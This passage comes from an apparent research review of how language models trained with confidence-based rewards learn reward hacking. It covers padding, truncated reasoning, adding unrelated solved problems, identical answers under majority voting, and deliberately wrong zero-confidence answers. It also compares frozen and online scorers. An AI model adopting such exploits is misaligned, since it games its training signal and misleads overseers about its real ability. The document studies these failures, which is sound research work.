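Repetition doesn't prove padding either. Zhao and colleagues show a model's answers to one programming question at different stages of training. At update 30, the model's plan lists the same final step twice, word for word, as numbers 5 and 6. By update 40, the duplicate is gone and the program is correct. A single repeated step like this is more likely a mistake than an exploit, since short repetitions tend to lower the score.

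Even a genuine loop may be unrelated to the reward, as the models tested by Duan and colleagues show, so evidence of padding has to come from a change during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B looped before it received any confidence reward. Loops came to dominate its output when it was trained on the token-entropy reward but became rarer when it was trained on self-certainty, which suggests that the token-entropy reward caused the increase.

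## Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation raises a confidence reward by leaving out reasoning that the scorer predicts poorly. Unlike a response that hits the length limit, a truncated response ends normally and can still give an answer.

Shorter reasoning can also be an improvement. Models trained on long reasoning often check the same step several times, and dropping unnecessary checks saves tokens without reducing accuracy. A model that has become more efficient in this way still solves more problems when it has a larger token budget, because it uses the extra tokens on problems that need them. A model that truncates its reasoning loses accuracy and stops early whatever its budget. Comparing results at two budgets can only distinguish these models if some problems need more tokens than the smaller budget allows, since otherwise the efficient model wouldn't improve either.

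In Jin and colleagues' programming experiments, shorter responses clearly came with better results in one comparison. An ordinary GRPO run, with test cases as the answer key, solved 15.4% of LiveCodeBench problems with responses of about 5,300 tokens. Another run with the same reward made three passes over each batch of rollouts instead of one and used a different clipping setting. It solved 17.7% of the problems with responses averaging 3,600 tokens.

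### Raw probability

Truncation is easiest to see with the raw probability reward, since cutting almost any part of a response raises the reward. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the logarithm of each response's probability, and response length and accuracy both fell sharply. The same model improved when they trained it on self-certainty, so the model and the problems it was trained on didn't cause the drop.

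He et al. found the same pattern when they rewarded Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the probability itself. The model's entropy fell, meaning it became more confident, as its answers became too brief.

Using the probability without its logarithm may make the problem worse. GRPO software divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards plus a small constant, often one millionth. The raw probabilities of long responses can be so much smaller than this constant that the whole group gets advantages close to zero. A response needs a probability of at least roughly one in a million to have much influence, and at 0.9 per token it falls below that after about 130 tokens. Long solutions would then hardly affect training, whether right or wrong.

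### Averaged rewards on programming problems

In the main experiment by Jin and colleagues, four averaged rewards all made responses much shorter, even though averaging removes the general preference for short responses.

Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had been fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples and wrote very long responses from the start. They used 6,753 competitive programming problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, a limit of 8,192 tokens and no KL penalty. The four confidence rewards were self-certainty, the token-entropy reward, mean log-probability and probability disparity, which is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position. The control was the ordinary GRPO run with test cases.

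| Measure | Early in training | Test cases, step 100 | Four confidence rewards, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | about 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Reasoning words | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2 to 5.3 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017 to 0.030 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 24.5 | 30.6 to 36.2 |
| Mean log-probability | −1.05 | −0.92 | −0.21 to −0.10 |

Responses became over 85% shorter, while confidence rose far more than in the control run. Repetition also increased, so a response could omit most of its reasoning and still contain some added padding.

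Accuracy held up at first. The token-entropy run peaked at 16.6% on LiveCodeBench around step 30, above the control's 15.4% at step 100, and the mean log-probability run peaked at 15.1% around step 50. All four runs then levelled off or declined. The self-certainty run did worst, falling from 15.2% around step 50 to 9.3% by step 200, when its responses averaged about 600 tokens.

The early peaks may have occurred because shortening helped more responses finish. The first responses averaged 7,300 tokens against a limit of 8,192, so many must have hit the limit, and a response that breaks off before its program is complete scores zero. The control run's responses also became shorter, but only to about 5,300 tokens. The confidence rewards kept encouraging shorter responses long after the limit was no longer a problem.

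### A larger budget stops helping

Jin and colleagues also tested the trained models with a larger limit of about 16,000 tokens. At step 80, the larger limit raised the control model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 25.2% to 28.6%. The models trained on confidence rewards no longer benefited from it at later checkpoints because they stopped long before either limit.

Extra attempts didn't make up for the missing reasoning. At step 80, with the larger limit, the control model solved 17.9% of LiveCodeBench problems on one attempt and 30.8% on at least one of eight attempts. Among the entropy-type rewards, mean log-probability did best on both measures, with 14.7% and 26.9%.

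Even with 32 attempts per problem, the share of AIME problems that the probability-disparity model solved at least once fell from 76.7% at step 80 to 60.0% at step 105. Either the model had lost reasoning that these problems need, or its 32 attempts had become nearly identical.

The same thing happened more slowly when Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems. Responses stayed long until about step 70, then shortened, and the benefit of the larger limit had mostly disappeared by step 136.

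### Fewer words such as "wait"

Truncation is likely to remove corrections and changes of approach more than other text, because they lower an averaged confidence score. These passages often open with words such as "but" and "wait".

*No Free Lunch* reports that such words became rarer when models were trained on mathematics with confidence rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better and only a little from better reasoning, while the later decline was in reasoning. The paper attributes the decline to the loss of these words, but the evidence is only that the two happened together.

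Ghimire and colleagues counted words such as "but", "however" and "wait" in answers to MATH500 problems. They compared Qwen2.5-3B trained on self-certainty with the same model trained on scores from a process reward model, a separate model that grades each step of a solution.

| Training step | Trained on self-certainty | Trained on process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
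| 20 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| 30 | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| 40 | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| 50 | 0.076 | 0.114 |
| 58 | 0.076 | 0.112 |

The frequency of words such as "wait" rose at first with both rewards, but with self-certainty it then fell below its starting level within one pass through the data. In Ghimire and colleagues' longer run with the same model and reward, accuracy rose quickly during the first pass, so a model can use fewer of these words while still improving. They also don't give a unit for the frequency. If they divided the count by response length, adding other text would lower the frequency even if the number of these words stayed the same.

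The figures for reasoning words in the programming experiment have a similar problem. Jin and colleagues call the measure a density in one place and a count in others. If it is a density, reasoning words disappeared faster than the rest of the text. If it is a count per response, it fell from 12.5 words in 7,300 tokens to about 5 in 900, so reasoning words became more common relative to length, although the shorter responses would still contain less reasoning. The fall in accuracy and the lost benefit of a larger budget are better evidence of truncation than either word count.

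### Other models

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a training limit of about 16,000 tokens and with two other models. Confidence rewards shortened responses by varying amounts in every case. The table gives LiveCodeBench accuracy at the end of these runs.

| Model | Test cases | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, longer limit | 18.5% | 14.5% (probability disparity) | 15.2% |
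| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1% | 17.1% (probability disparity) | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% (self-certainty) | not tested |

The random-reward figure for Qwen2.5-Coder comes from a test with the longer limit, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others in its row. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, random rewards gave better results than all four confidence rewards, which suggests that the confidence rewards harmed the model rather than merely failing to improve it.

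Qwen3-4B is an exception. It scored almost seven percentage points higher when trained with self-certainty than with the answer key, and the lead lasted until training ended at step 105. Its responses also stayed longer with self-certainty and token entropy than with the other two confidence rewards. But self-certainty's advantage was limited to one set of problems. On a newer version of LiveCodeBench, self-certainty and the answer key were almost equal (26.3% and 26.5%), and the answer key was slightly better on the AIME. Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the model's greater capacity, but size can't be the whole explanation because the larger Qwen2.5-Coder did badly.

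### Why the same rewards can lengthen or shorten responses

Rewarding self-certainty made Qwen2.5-3B write more in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues and Ghimire and colleagues, but it made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B write far less. This is probably because the two models start with different kinds of responses, though this is an inference from the add-and-delete rule. A model trained on long reasoning has thousands of uncertain tokens to delete and little room to add more, whereas a base model that writes short solutions has plenty of room to add tokens but few to delete.

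Suppose a long response contains 6,000 tokens of exploratory reasoning with an average self-certainty of 23, followed by a 1,000-token solution averaging 32. A short response contains 100 uncertain tokens averaging 18 and another 400 averaging 21. Padding averages 32 in both cases. These scores are invented, but the limits come from the experiments.

| Response | Limit | Original average | Uncertain part deleted | Padded to the limit |
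|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 8,192 | 24.3 | 32.0 | 25.4 |
| Short | 3,072 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 30.1 |

Deleting works much better than padding for the long response and much worse for the short one. Doubling the limit wouldn't change this, because padding the long response to 16,384 tokens would raise its average to only 28.7. This fits the shortening that Jin and colleagues observed with the longer training limit.

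The calculation assumes that the final solution is just as predictable without the preceding reasoning. That is unlikely to be exactly true, but the solution's average would have to fall by nearly eight points to cancel the gain. Scoring the reasoning and the final program separately, before training, would test the explanation directly, but Jin and colleagues report only averages over whole responses.

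In the paper's main results, all four rewards had produced short responses by step 100. But in the appendix, the runs with token entropy, mean log-probability and probability disparity ended with responses of 8,000 tokens or more at steps 150 to 170, apparently with the same settings. With 8 or 12 rollouts per problem instead of 16, these three rewards produced responses of roughly 950 to 1,400 tokens.

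Responses may have first shrunk and later turned into loops. The scores make this plausible. The long mean log-probability run ended with an average of about −0.006 per token, compared with −0.145 in a run that ended with short responses, so very predictable long text scored even better than a short answer. However, Jin and colleagues don't describe such a reversal, and they report that responses in the token-entropy run grew from 7,290 to about 8,100 tokens.

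Rewarding self-certainty led to short responses in every setting tested with this model. This fits the idea that a loop gets nearly the best possible entropy score but not necessarily the highest self-certainty. It also means that whether a policy pads or truncates depends on the reward and the training settings as well as the starting response.

### Other explanations for the shortening

The main programming runs had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. But when Jin and colleagues added one with the same weight as Intuitor's, responses in the self-certainty run still shrank to about 1,460 tokens by step 80. With the other three rewards, the penalty prevented the very long outputs and left responses of about 1,000 to 1,200 tokens. The lack of a penalty therefore doesn't explain why truncation happens, though adding one may slow it.

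Programming problems might encourage shorter responses than mathematics problems. Code has strict syntax and may be easier to predict than the prose around it, so a policy could raise its average confidence by dropping the prose. This might explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote less even though it isn't a long-reasoning model. But Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems, and it added plans and explanations.

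Responses shortened in mathematics as well as programming. In the mathematics experiments in *No Free Lunch*, which also used a KL penalty, some combinations of model and reward ended with a sudden, drastic fall in response length, accompanied by extremely large gradients. Gradients determine how much an update changes the model's weights, so training may have broken down numerically. These runs are therefore weaker evidence of truncation than the gradual shortening in the programming experiments.

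GRPO usually divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which could also play a part. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this gives each token in a short response more weight. The update therefore favours short responses among those with positive advantages. Among those with negative advantages, it favours long responses, because it penalises each of their tokens less. The paper's variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, removes this division too.

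Researchers disagree about how much the division matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a similar fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that after GRPO training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's incorrect responses tended to be longer than its correct ones. This is consistent with the bias, but difficult problems can also make responses longer and less accurate. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects on positive and negative responses roughly balance in GRPO, so the overall bias is small.

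With a confidence reward, dividing by response length could speed up truncation once short responses start to score higher. If a 1,000-token response has an advantage of 1 and a 7,000-token response has an advantage of −1, each token in the short response gets seven times as much weight. But the division can't explain why short responses start to score higher. Zhao and colleagues and Ghimire and colleagues both give a GRPO formula that includes it, yet self-certainty made their 3-billion-parameter models write longer responses.

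### Truncation with an answer key

Models can also cut their reasoning short when the reward comes from correct answers. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether content broke the company's rules, rewarding them only for a correct final label. In a typical run, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, sometimes with almost no content before the answer "true" or "false".

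The shorter explanations appeared to contain fewer factual errors, mainly because they made fewer claims. Accuracy stopped improving early, and there is no report of a later collapse. With only two possible labels, a model can often be right without writing out its reasons, so the reward gives it little incentive to keep them. The shorter reasoning may have reduced label accuracy only slightly, but it left human reviewers with much less to check.

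A model is far less likely to guess a correct solution to a programming problem. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, confidence rewards cut responses to about 1,000 tokens, while responses from the policy trained on test cases stayed at about 5,300 tokens on the same problems. A general tendency of reinforcement learning to shorten responses therefore can't explain most of the difference.

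## Solving an easier problem

In substitution, a model raises its confidence reward by solving a problem other than the one in the prompt. Substitution could take at least four forms, but researchers have clearly documented only the first two in models trained on confidence rewards.

| Form | What the policy writes | Seen with a confidence reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Added problem | An answer to the question, then a new problem and its solution | Yes |
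| Drift | One unrelated problem after another | Yes |
| Simpler question | An easier version of the question, solved instead of the original | No known reports |
| Ignored question | The same answer whatever the question | Only as meaningless repetition |

The last entry is the run where Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the token-entropy reward and the model wrote the same character for every prompt. The reported cases of added problems and drift all come from runs that used self-certainty as the reward, including one with a frozen scorer.

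### A response with three problems

Ghimire and colleagues show a response from Qwen2.5-3B after prolonged training on self-certainty. The model is asked for the remainder when a + b is divided by 35, given that a leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 70 and b leaves a remainder of 99 when divided by 105. It writes the sum as 70k + 105m + 163, divides 163 by 35, and answers 23. This is correct because 70 and 105 are both multiples of 35.

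The prompt tells the model to stop there. Instead, it sets itself a new exercise, which is to find the eigenvectors of a 3 × 3 matrix of fractions. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is called its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are the solutions of a cubic equation, which the model gives as

λ³ − (1/3)λ² − (100/9)λ + 100/9 = 0.

It then lists 2, −2 and 1 as approximate solutions. None of them works, because substituting them into the left-hand side gives about −4.4, 24 and 0.67 instead of zero.

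The cubic is wrong as well. The coefficient of λ² should be 5/3, not −1/3, because it equals minus the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The correct cubic has only one real solution, about 1.47, so the matrix can't have three real eigenvalues. The model also lists (0, 0, 1) as an eigenvector, but multiplying the matrix by this vector gives (−14/3, −16/3, −2/3), which is not a multiple of (0, 0, 1).

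The model makes up a third problem, multiplying a 4 × 2 matrix by 9/25. It gets the first four entries right, and the output ends partway through the fifth.

The added problems are therefore "easier" only in the sense that much of the text in their solutions looks very predictable, which is what the reward depends on. Finding eigenvectors is more advanced than finding a remainder, and the model fails at it. But the eigenvector solution repeatedly copies the same matrix with small changes to the diagonal, and the multiplication fills in one formula with different numbers. Both solutions include the sentence "Let's go through the steps in detail." Ghimire and colleagues don't report scores for separate parts of the response, so the predictability of this text is an inference from its wording.

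Inventing a question may lower the score at first, since the entries of a made-up matrix could be almost anything. As a hypothetical example, suppose a 400-token answer has an average self-certainty of 20, and the policy adds a 60-token question averaging 16. The average falls to 19.5. If the solution to the new question averages 26, its first 40 tokens bring the overall average back to 20, and a 600-token solution raises it to 23.2. A policy might therefore gain more from solving its own problems than from just listing them.

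### The habit can exist before training

Zhao and colleagues found that, even before its first training update, Qwen2.5-7B would solve the problem it was given and then go straight on to an unrelated one. This became more pronounced as they trained it with the recipe they had used for smaller models, and the model's behaviour collapsed very early.

A base model learns to continue documents, and many documents contain one exercise after another, so a new exercise is a natural continuation once the first is finished. The added problems in the transcript read like a worksheet, and one requires answers to three decimal places. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it.

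If a policy sometimes runs on to another problem after finishing the one it was given, a confidence reward can reinforce the habit from the start of training. If 5% of rollouts do this, about 30% of groups of seven contain at least one such rollout. With 128 problems per update, that is 38 or 39 groups. Whenever the longer rollout scores highest in its group, GRPO makes running on more likely. Grading against an answer key doesn't create this incentive, because a second problem earns no extra reward.

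As with loops, the increase in this habit during training is better evidence of an exploit than the habit itself, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the 7-billion-parameter model ran on at each stage.

### Has anyone seen a model replace the question?

No one seems to have reported a policy responding to a confidence reward by restating the question in a simpler form and solving that instead. He et al. compared five rewards and found gradual decline, overly short answers and repetition, but they don't mention policies replacing the question.

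This is weak evidence that models don't solve easier problems than the ones they are given. He and colleagues tracked accuracy, entropy and response length, but a policy that solved a simpler question could still write responses of normal length, and its drop in accuracy would look like ordinary decline. To detect the substitution, someone would have to compare the question with the problem that the response solves.

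Models have been observed adding a new problem after their answer, but not replacing the original problem. This is a little surprising, because under the add-and-delete rule, replacing a whole response with predictable text raises the score more than adding the same text to the end. The likely reason is that GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already samples. A policy nearly always begins by answering the question in the prompt, but it is fairly likely to pose a new question once it has finished.

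The KL penalty also makes it harder for the policy to replace the original question. If the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, the penalty's estimate for that token is 0.19, and if it makes the token 1,000 times as likely, the estimate is 5.9. Starting a new question immediately after the prompt would probably require a much larger change in probability than starting one after the answer.

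Incomplete questions may remove this obstacle. Zhao and colleagues report that a model trained on them can become more confident in writing its own problem-like text than in answering. This is the closest known case to a model replacing its problem under a confidence reward. But the original question has no answer, so the model isn't avoiding a problem it could have solved. Zhao and colleagues also give no example of the text, so it is unclear whether the model solves the problems it writes.

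*Know When to Explore* (2025) combines a certainty signal with a check of the final answer. The model sometimes wrote Python code instead of reasoning through the problem. The paper classifies this as reward hacking and gives such solutions a reward of zero. However, it describes the model as exploiting the answer check, so this is not clear evidence about certainty rewards.

### Lost reasoning or lost answers?

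The model in the transcript solved its assigned problem, but a grader could mark the response wrong. If the model also boxes the answer to the problem it added, a grader that reads the first box finds 23, while one that reads the last box finds a list of eigenvectors. Some of the accuracy loss in these experiments may therefore come from the model continuing after it has answered, rather than from faulty reasoning. This is an inference that depends on how the grader chooses an answer.

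Ghimire and colleagues require a boxed answer during training. *Know When to Explore* searches for a boxed answer and compares it with the answer key using a program called Math-Verify. Neither paper specifies which box counts if there are several.

Test results from Ghimire and colleagues give some evidence that answer extraction matters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B in two separate runs, each with six passes through the MATH problems. One run used self-certainty as the reward, and the other used scores from a process reward model. The table shows the fraction of test problems solved.

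| Test | Before training | Self-certainty | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.686 | 0.011 | 0.746 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 0.578 | 0.124 | 0.620 |
| Minerva Math (university-level problems) | 0.096 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 0.135 | 0.129 | 0.145 |

After training on self-certainty, the model's mathematics scores collapsed but its programming score barely changed. It also did much worse on school word problems than on competition problems. A general loss of reasoning should have lowered the programming score too and hurt harder problems more. A change in how the model ends its mathematics responses fits these results better, although the damage could also be specific to prompts like those in training.

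In the process reward model run, training accuracy suddenly dropped because the model stopped putting its answers in boxes. In one example, it correctly worked out that an icosahedron has 36 interior diagonals but received no credit. Yet the final model did better than the starting model on GSM8K and MATH500, whose graders apparently accepted answers that the training grader rejected. On Minerva Math, it scored only 0.4%, the same as the self-certainty model, so a score near zero doesn't prove that a model can no longer reason.

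Answer extraction could explain the whole decline only if added problems were very common. If the self-certainty model still reasoned as well as before training and every added problem made the grader reject the response, 98% of its GSM8K responses and 79% of its MATH500 responses would need to contain one. Ghimire and colleagues don't report how many did. One printed response with a correct first answer isn't enough to show that extraction explains the whole decline, and it is quite possible that the model lost some reasoning ability.

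Researchers could check whether the model really became worse at mathematics by cutting each saved response after its first final answer and grading it again. Accuracy would recover if the model had solved the original problem and the added text had hidden the answer, and would stay low if the model had become worse.

### The same answer to every question

A policy can ignore the question more completely when the reward comes from majority voting. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by sampling 32 responses to each problem and rewarding those that matched the most common final answer. When the model trained on the DAPO problems, its accuracy on separate competition tests at first rose about as quickly as it did when an answer key determined the reward, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed.

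The voting reward jumped at the same time, and the policy moved sharply away from its starting model. Its responses became almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly independent of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal strategy for the reward. When all responses give the same answer, they all agree with the majority, even though the policy hasn't solved the problem.

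Such a policy is also hard to correct. In their training algorithm, as in GRPO, when all the responses in a group agree, every advantage is zero, so only the KL penalty pushes the policy back towards its starting point. They gave that penalty a weight of only 0.001.

Averaged confidence rewards give a policy less reason to settle on a fixed final answer. A voting reward depends only on the final answer, so the rest of the response can be anything. A confidence reward averages over all the tokens, so random text would lower the score badly, and a predictable five-token answer would have little effect on the score of a 500-token response. A policy could still score well by writing the same response to every prompt, but the whole response would have to be predictable, not just its last line.

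### Deliberately wrong answers

A model can also make its task easier by giving an answer that it expects to be wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026) studies rewards for models that answer a question and state how confident they are. These rewards differ from confidence rewards because the model writes its confidence as a number, and an answer key determines whether the answer is right.

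One common measure, the Brier score, penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome. A right answer earns −(1 − c)² and a wrong answer earns −c². A model can therefore get the highest possible reward, zero, by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on this reward alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets they used.

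Rewarding correct answers as well doesn't always remove the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc², where k is the weight on accurate confidence. If the model has a probability p of being right and states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is

p − kp(1 − p).

With k = 2, the expected reward for an honest attempt is negative whenever p is between zero and one half. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns zero. With k = 1, the expected reward is p², so an honest attempt is always at least as good as a deliberately wrong answer.

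Tan and colleagues tested both versions on a reading task after randomly removing some source passages. The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fit the calculation.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions but more than half on hard ones. In the final training batch, all eight of its responses to one question were phrases such as "Unknown", each with zero confidence. Many hard questions were still worth attempting, even though "Unknown" can be a reasonable reply when passages are missing. The model trained only on correct answers got more than twice as many of them right.

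The incentive doesn't always change behaviour. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the k = 2 reward left accuracy on hard questions almost unchanged, at 31.9% compared with 32.3%, even though giving up should give a higher reward on average when the success rate is this far below one half.

Lowering k to 1 removes the incentive only because the reward includes a separate term for correct answers. A confidence reward computed from token probabilities has no such term, so changing its weight can't make solving the original question earn a higher reward than solving another one.

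## Frozen and updated scorers

A confidence reward can come from a frozen scorer, which keeps the policy's starting weights, or from an online scorer, which is the current policy itself. Zhao and colleagues compared the two and concluded that updating the scorer prevents exploitation, but longer runs suggest that updating only delays it.

### The frozen-scorer experiment

Both runs in the comparison used self-certainty as the reward, one with a frozen scorer and the other with an online scorer, as in ordinary Intuitor. Zhao and colleagues used 224 responses per update, a quarter of the 896 in their main runs. The model was apparently Qwen2.5-3B, the paper's default, trained on the MATH problems.

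Around update 100, the policy with the frozen scorer learned to answer the question and then add another problem that was already solved. Its responses suddenly became much longer and its validation accuracy collapsed, while the online run stayed stable.

If each problem had seven responses, as in the main runs, each update covered 32 problems and a full pass through the 7,500 MATH problems took about 234 updates. The frozen run therefore failed after about 22,400 responses, less than halfway through its first pass. A main run uses about 52,000 responses but makes only 58 updates, so it's unclear whether a frozen scorer would have lasted through a main run. Small batches also make each update noisier, which may have made the frozen run fail sooner. But the frozen and updated runs used the same batch size, so batch size can't explain the difference between them.

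The paper's text doesn't state how long the online run lasted or whether either run in the comparison was repeated with different random seeds. Its description of the general training recipe is also inconsistent with the paper's table of settings.

| Setting | Text | Table of settings |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight β, smaller models | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Learning rate, smaller models | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
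| Responses per problem, larger models | 16 | 14 |

The table is probably right about the learning rate, since Ghimire and colleagues, who say they kept the same settings, used 3 × 10⁻⁶. But their KL weight of 0.005 matches the text. The KL weight matters more here because the penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a weight ten times smaller would leave the policy freer to exploit either scorer.

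Zhao and colleagues also checked whether self-certainty still distinguished right answers from wrong ones after training. On MATH500, it distinguished them better in the Intuitor model than in the model trained with an answer key, and the researchers saw no signs of exploitation.

However, a model can pass this kind of check after its accuracy has collapsed. Ghimire and colleagues ran the same statistical test on a model trained with online self-certainty. The effect size was 0.59, so a randomly chosen correct answer had higher self-certainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 59% of the time, compared with only 44% for the starting model. Yet the test statistics imply that the trained model solved about 62 of the 500 problems, which matches the accuracy of the final, collapsed checkpoint.

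### Why updating the scorer might help

Zhao and colleagues attribute the online run's stability to the reward changing along with the policy. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A frozen scorer is a fixed target, because it always gives the same response to the same prompt the same score.
2. The policy can find text that this scorer rates highly, even if the text doesn't help to solve the problem.
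3. An online scorer changes with the policy, so text that the policy has found loses its advantage.

The first premise is true by definition. The frozen run supports the second, at least for self-certainty, but some frozen scorers are harder to exploit.

Ghimire and colleagues also froze the process reward model in their experiments, GenPRM-7B. It judges each paragraph of a solution and whether the solution is complete, and the reward combined the lowest paragraph score with the completeness score. An extra paragraph can lower the lowest score but can't raise it, so padding a complete solution gains little. Response length stayed stable, and accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 didn't collapse. The frozen self-certainty scorer therefore probably failed as much because it averaged confidence over tokens as because its weights were frozen.

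The third premise is the doubtful one, though it has a plausible case. The policy can raise its score under a frozen scorer only by changing what it writes, but under an online scorer the score can also rise because the policy becomes more confident in text it already writes. Every rollout contains an attempt at the original problem, while few contain an added problem, so at first the policy's confidence may grow faster for its solutions than for its padding.

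Suppose a 400-token solution has an average self-certainty of 20, and an added 300-token problem averages 30. The online scores in the table are invented to show how the incentive could change.

| Scorer | Solution | Added problem | Whole response | Gain from padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 20 | 30 | 24.3 | 4.3 |
| Online, after some training | 27 | 29 | 27.9 | 0.9 |
| Online, once padding is common | 27 | 34 | 30.0 | 3.0 |

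If ordinary solutions differ from one another by a point or two, a gain of 4.3 will usually put the padded response at the top of its group, while a gain of 0.9 often won't. The smaller gain could delay the exploit but wouldn't remove the incentive, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group and can turn a small lead into a large advantage.

### Why the protection might not last

An online scorer also becomes more confident in whatever the policy repeats. When a padded rollout gets the highest reward in its group, GRPO makes the padding more likely. The updated policy then scores the next batch, and it will probably be more confident in similar padding. The last row of the table shows how the gain could grow again. Online scoring has no mechanism for lowering a text's score when the policy has used that text to raise its reward.

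He and colleagues describe this feedback loop mathematically. When the reward is the raw probability of a response, making a response more likely raises its reward, which strengthens the incentive to make it more likely still. They leave self-certainty out of this argument because it doesn't depend directly on which tokens the policy samples, so an unlikely response can score highly. But they still expect self-certainty to make the policy's distributions more concentrated.

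The earlier sharpening example, in which the reward is the logarithm of a response's probability, gives a baseline for the effect of updating the scorer. With a frozen scorer and a KL weight β of 0.1, the best policy raised the odds between two responses from 1.5 to 1.5¹¹. Further training would not raise them more, because that policy already maximizes the objective.

Now suppose the sharpened policy becomes the new scorer, while the KL penalty still refers to the original model. The new best policy has odds of

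1.5 × (1.5¹¹)¹⁰ = 1.5¹¹¹,

or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ to 1. Another replacement raises the exponent to 1,111. If β is greater than 1, repeated replacements instead settle at an exponent of β/(β − 1). If β is 1 or less, the odds grow without limit.

This calculation assumes that training finds the best policy before each replacement, ignores GRPO's rescaling of rewards, and covers sharpening rather than padding. But it shows that a frozen scorer can provide a stopping point that an online scorer removes, the opposite of what the third premise implies.

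He et al. argue that a reward based on the model's own confidence changes along with the model and can amplify arbitrary patterns, while a compiler or proof checker remains equally reliable.

### Longer runs with an online scorer

Ghimire and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether an online scorer's protection lasts. In their long self-certainty run with Qwen2.5-3B, they used an online scorer for all 300 updates, but GSM8K accuracy still fell almost to zero. The model had learned the same exploit as in the frozen run.

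Long training alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. The same model, trained with an answer key for 300 updates, reached 0.846 on GSM8K and 0.672 on MATH500, both well above its starting scores. Some of the lost accuracy may come from graders extracting the wrong answer, but the added problems are an exploit either way.

These results are compatible with the stable online run. The frozen run failed after about 22,400 responses. The online run by Ghimire and colleagues was still improving during its first pass through the data (about 52,500 responses) and failed at some point in the next five passes. An online run that ended after one or two passes could easily have looked safe. But the batch sizes differed by a factor of about four, so we can't determine from these two papers how long updating the scorer delays failure.

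A larger model gave mixed results. Ghimire and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO, a set of harder mathematics problems.

| Test | Before training | Answer key | Online self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.571 | 0.679 | 0.466 |
| MATH500 | 0.614 | 0.720 | 0.698 |
| Minerva Math | 0.121 | 0.342 | 0.368 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

The model's score fell ten points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but rose sharply on the harder mathematics tests, where it came close to the answer-key model or slightly surpassed it, so its performance did not collapse in general. The GSM8K fall is far larger than the stated error of about 1.4 points, but there is no sample output to show whether added problems caused it.

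This run may also have been too short to test the scorer. The paper states that all models trained for six passes through their data, but its settings table lists only 73 updates for the 7-billion-parameter model. Six passes through DAPO in 73 updates would require more than 1,000 problems per update, compared with about 128 in the smaller model's run. The learning rate was also only a third of the smaller model's. The larger model may be more resistant to exploitation, but the shorter run and lower learning rate could explain the result just as well.

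Zhao and colleagues themselves had trouble with Qwen2.5-7B. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, its performance rose briefly and then declined. Lowering the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁶ prevented the decline. They used an online scorer at both rates, so online scoring alone didn't keep training stable. They don't describe the outputs from this comparison, but they had already seen the model add unrelated problems under their original recipe.

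The self-certainty run by He and colleagues declined slowly but did not collapse within one pass. They also combined the most stable settings they had found and trained for longer, apparently with majority voting as the reward. Accuracy still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes. Majority voting isn't a confidence reward in the sense used here, but it also changes with the policy, and this did not prevent the collapse.

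The evidence suggests that an online scorer delays exploitation, but doesn't show that it prevents it. Evidence for the delay comes mainly from one direct comparison. A better test would train with both scorers at the same batch size, use several random seeds, and continue until the online runs either failed or had lasted many times longer than the frozen ones.

### Optimising self-certainty directly

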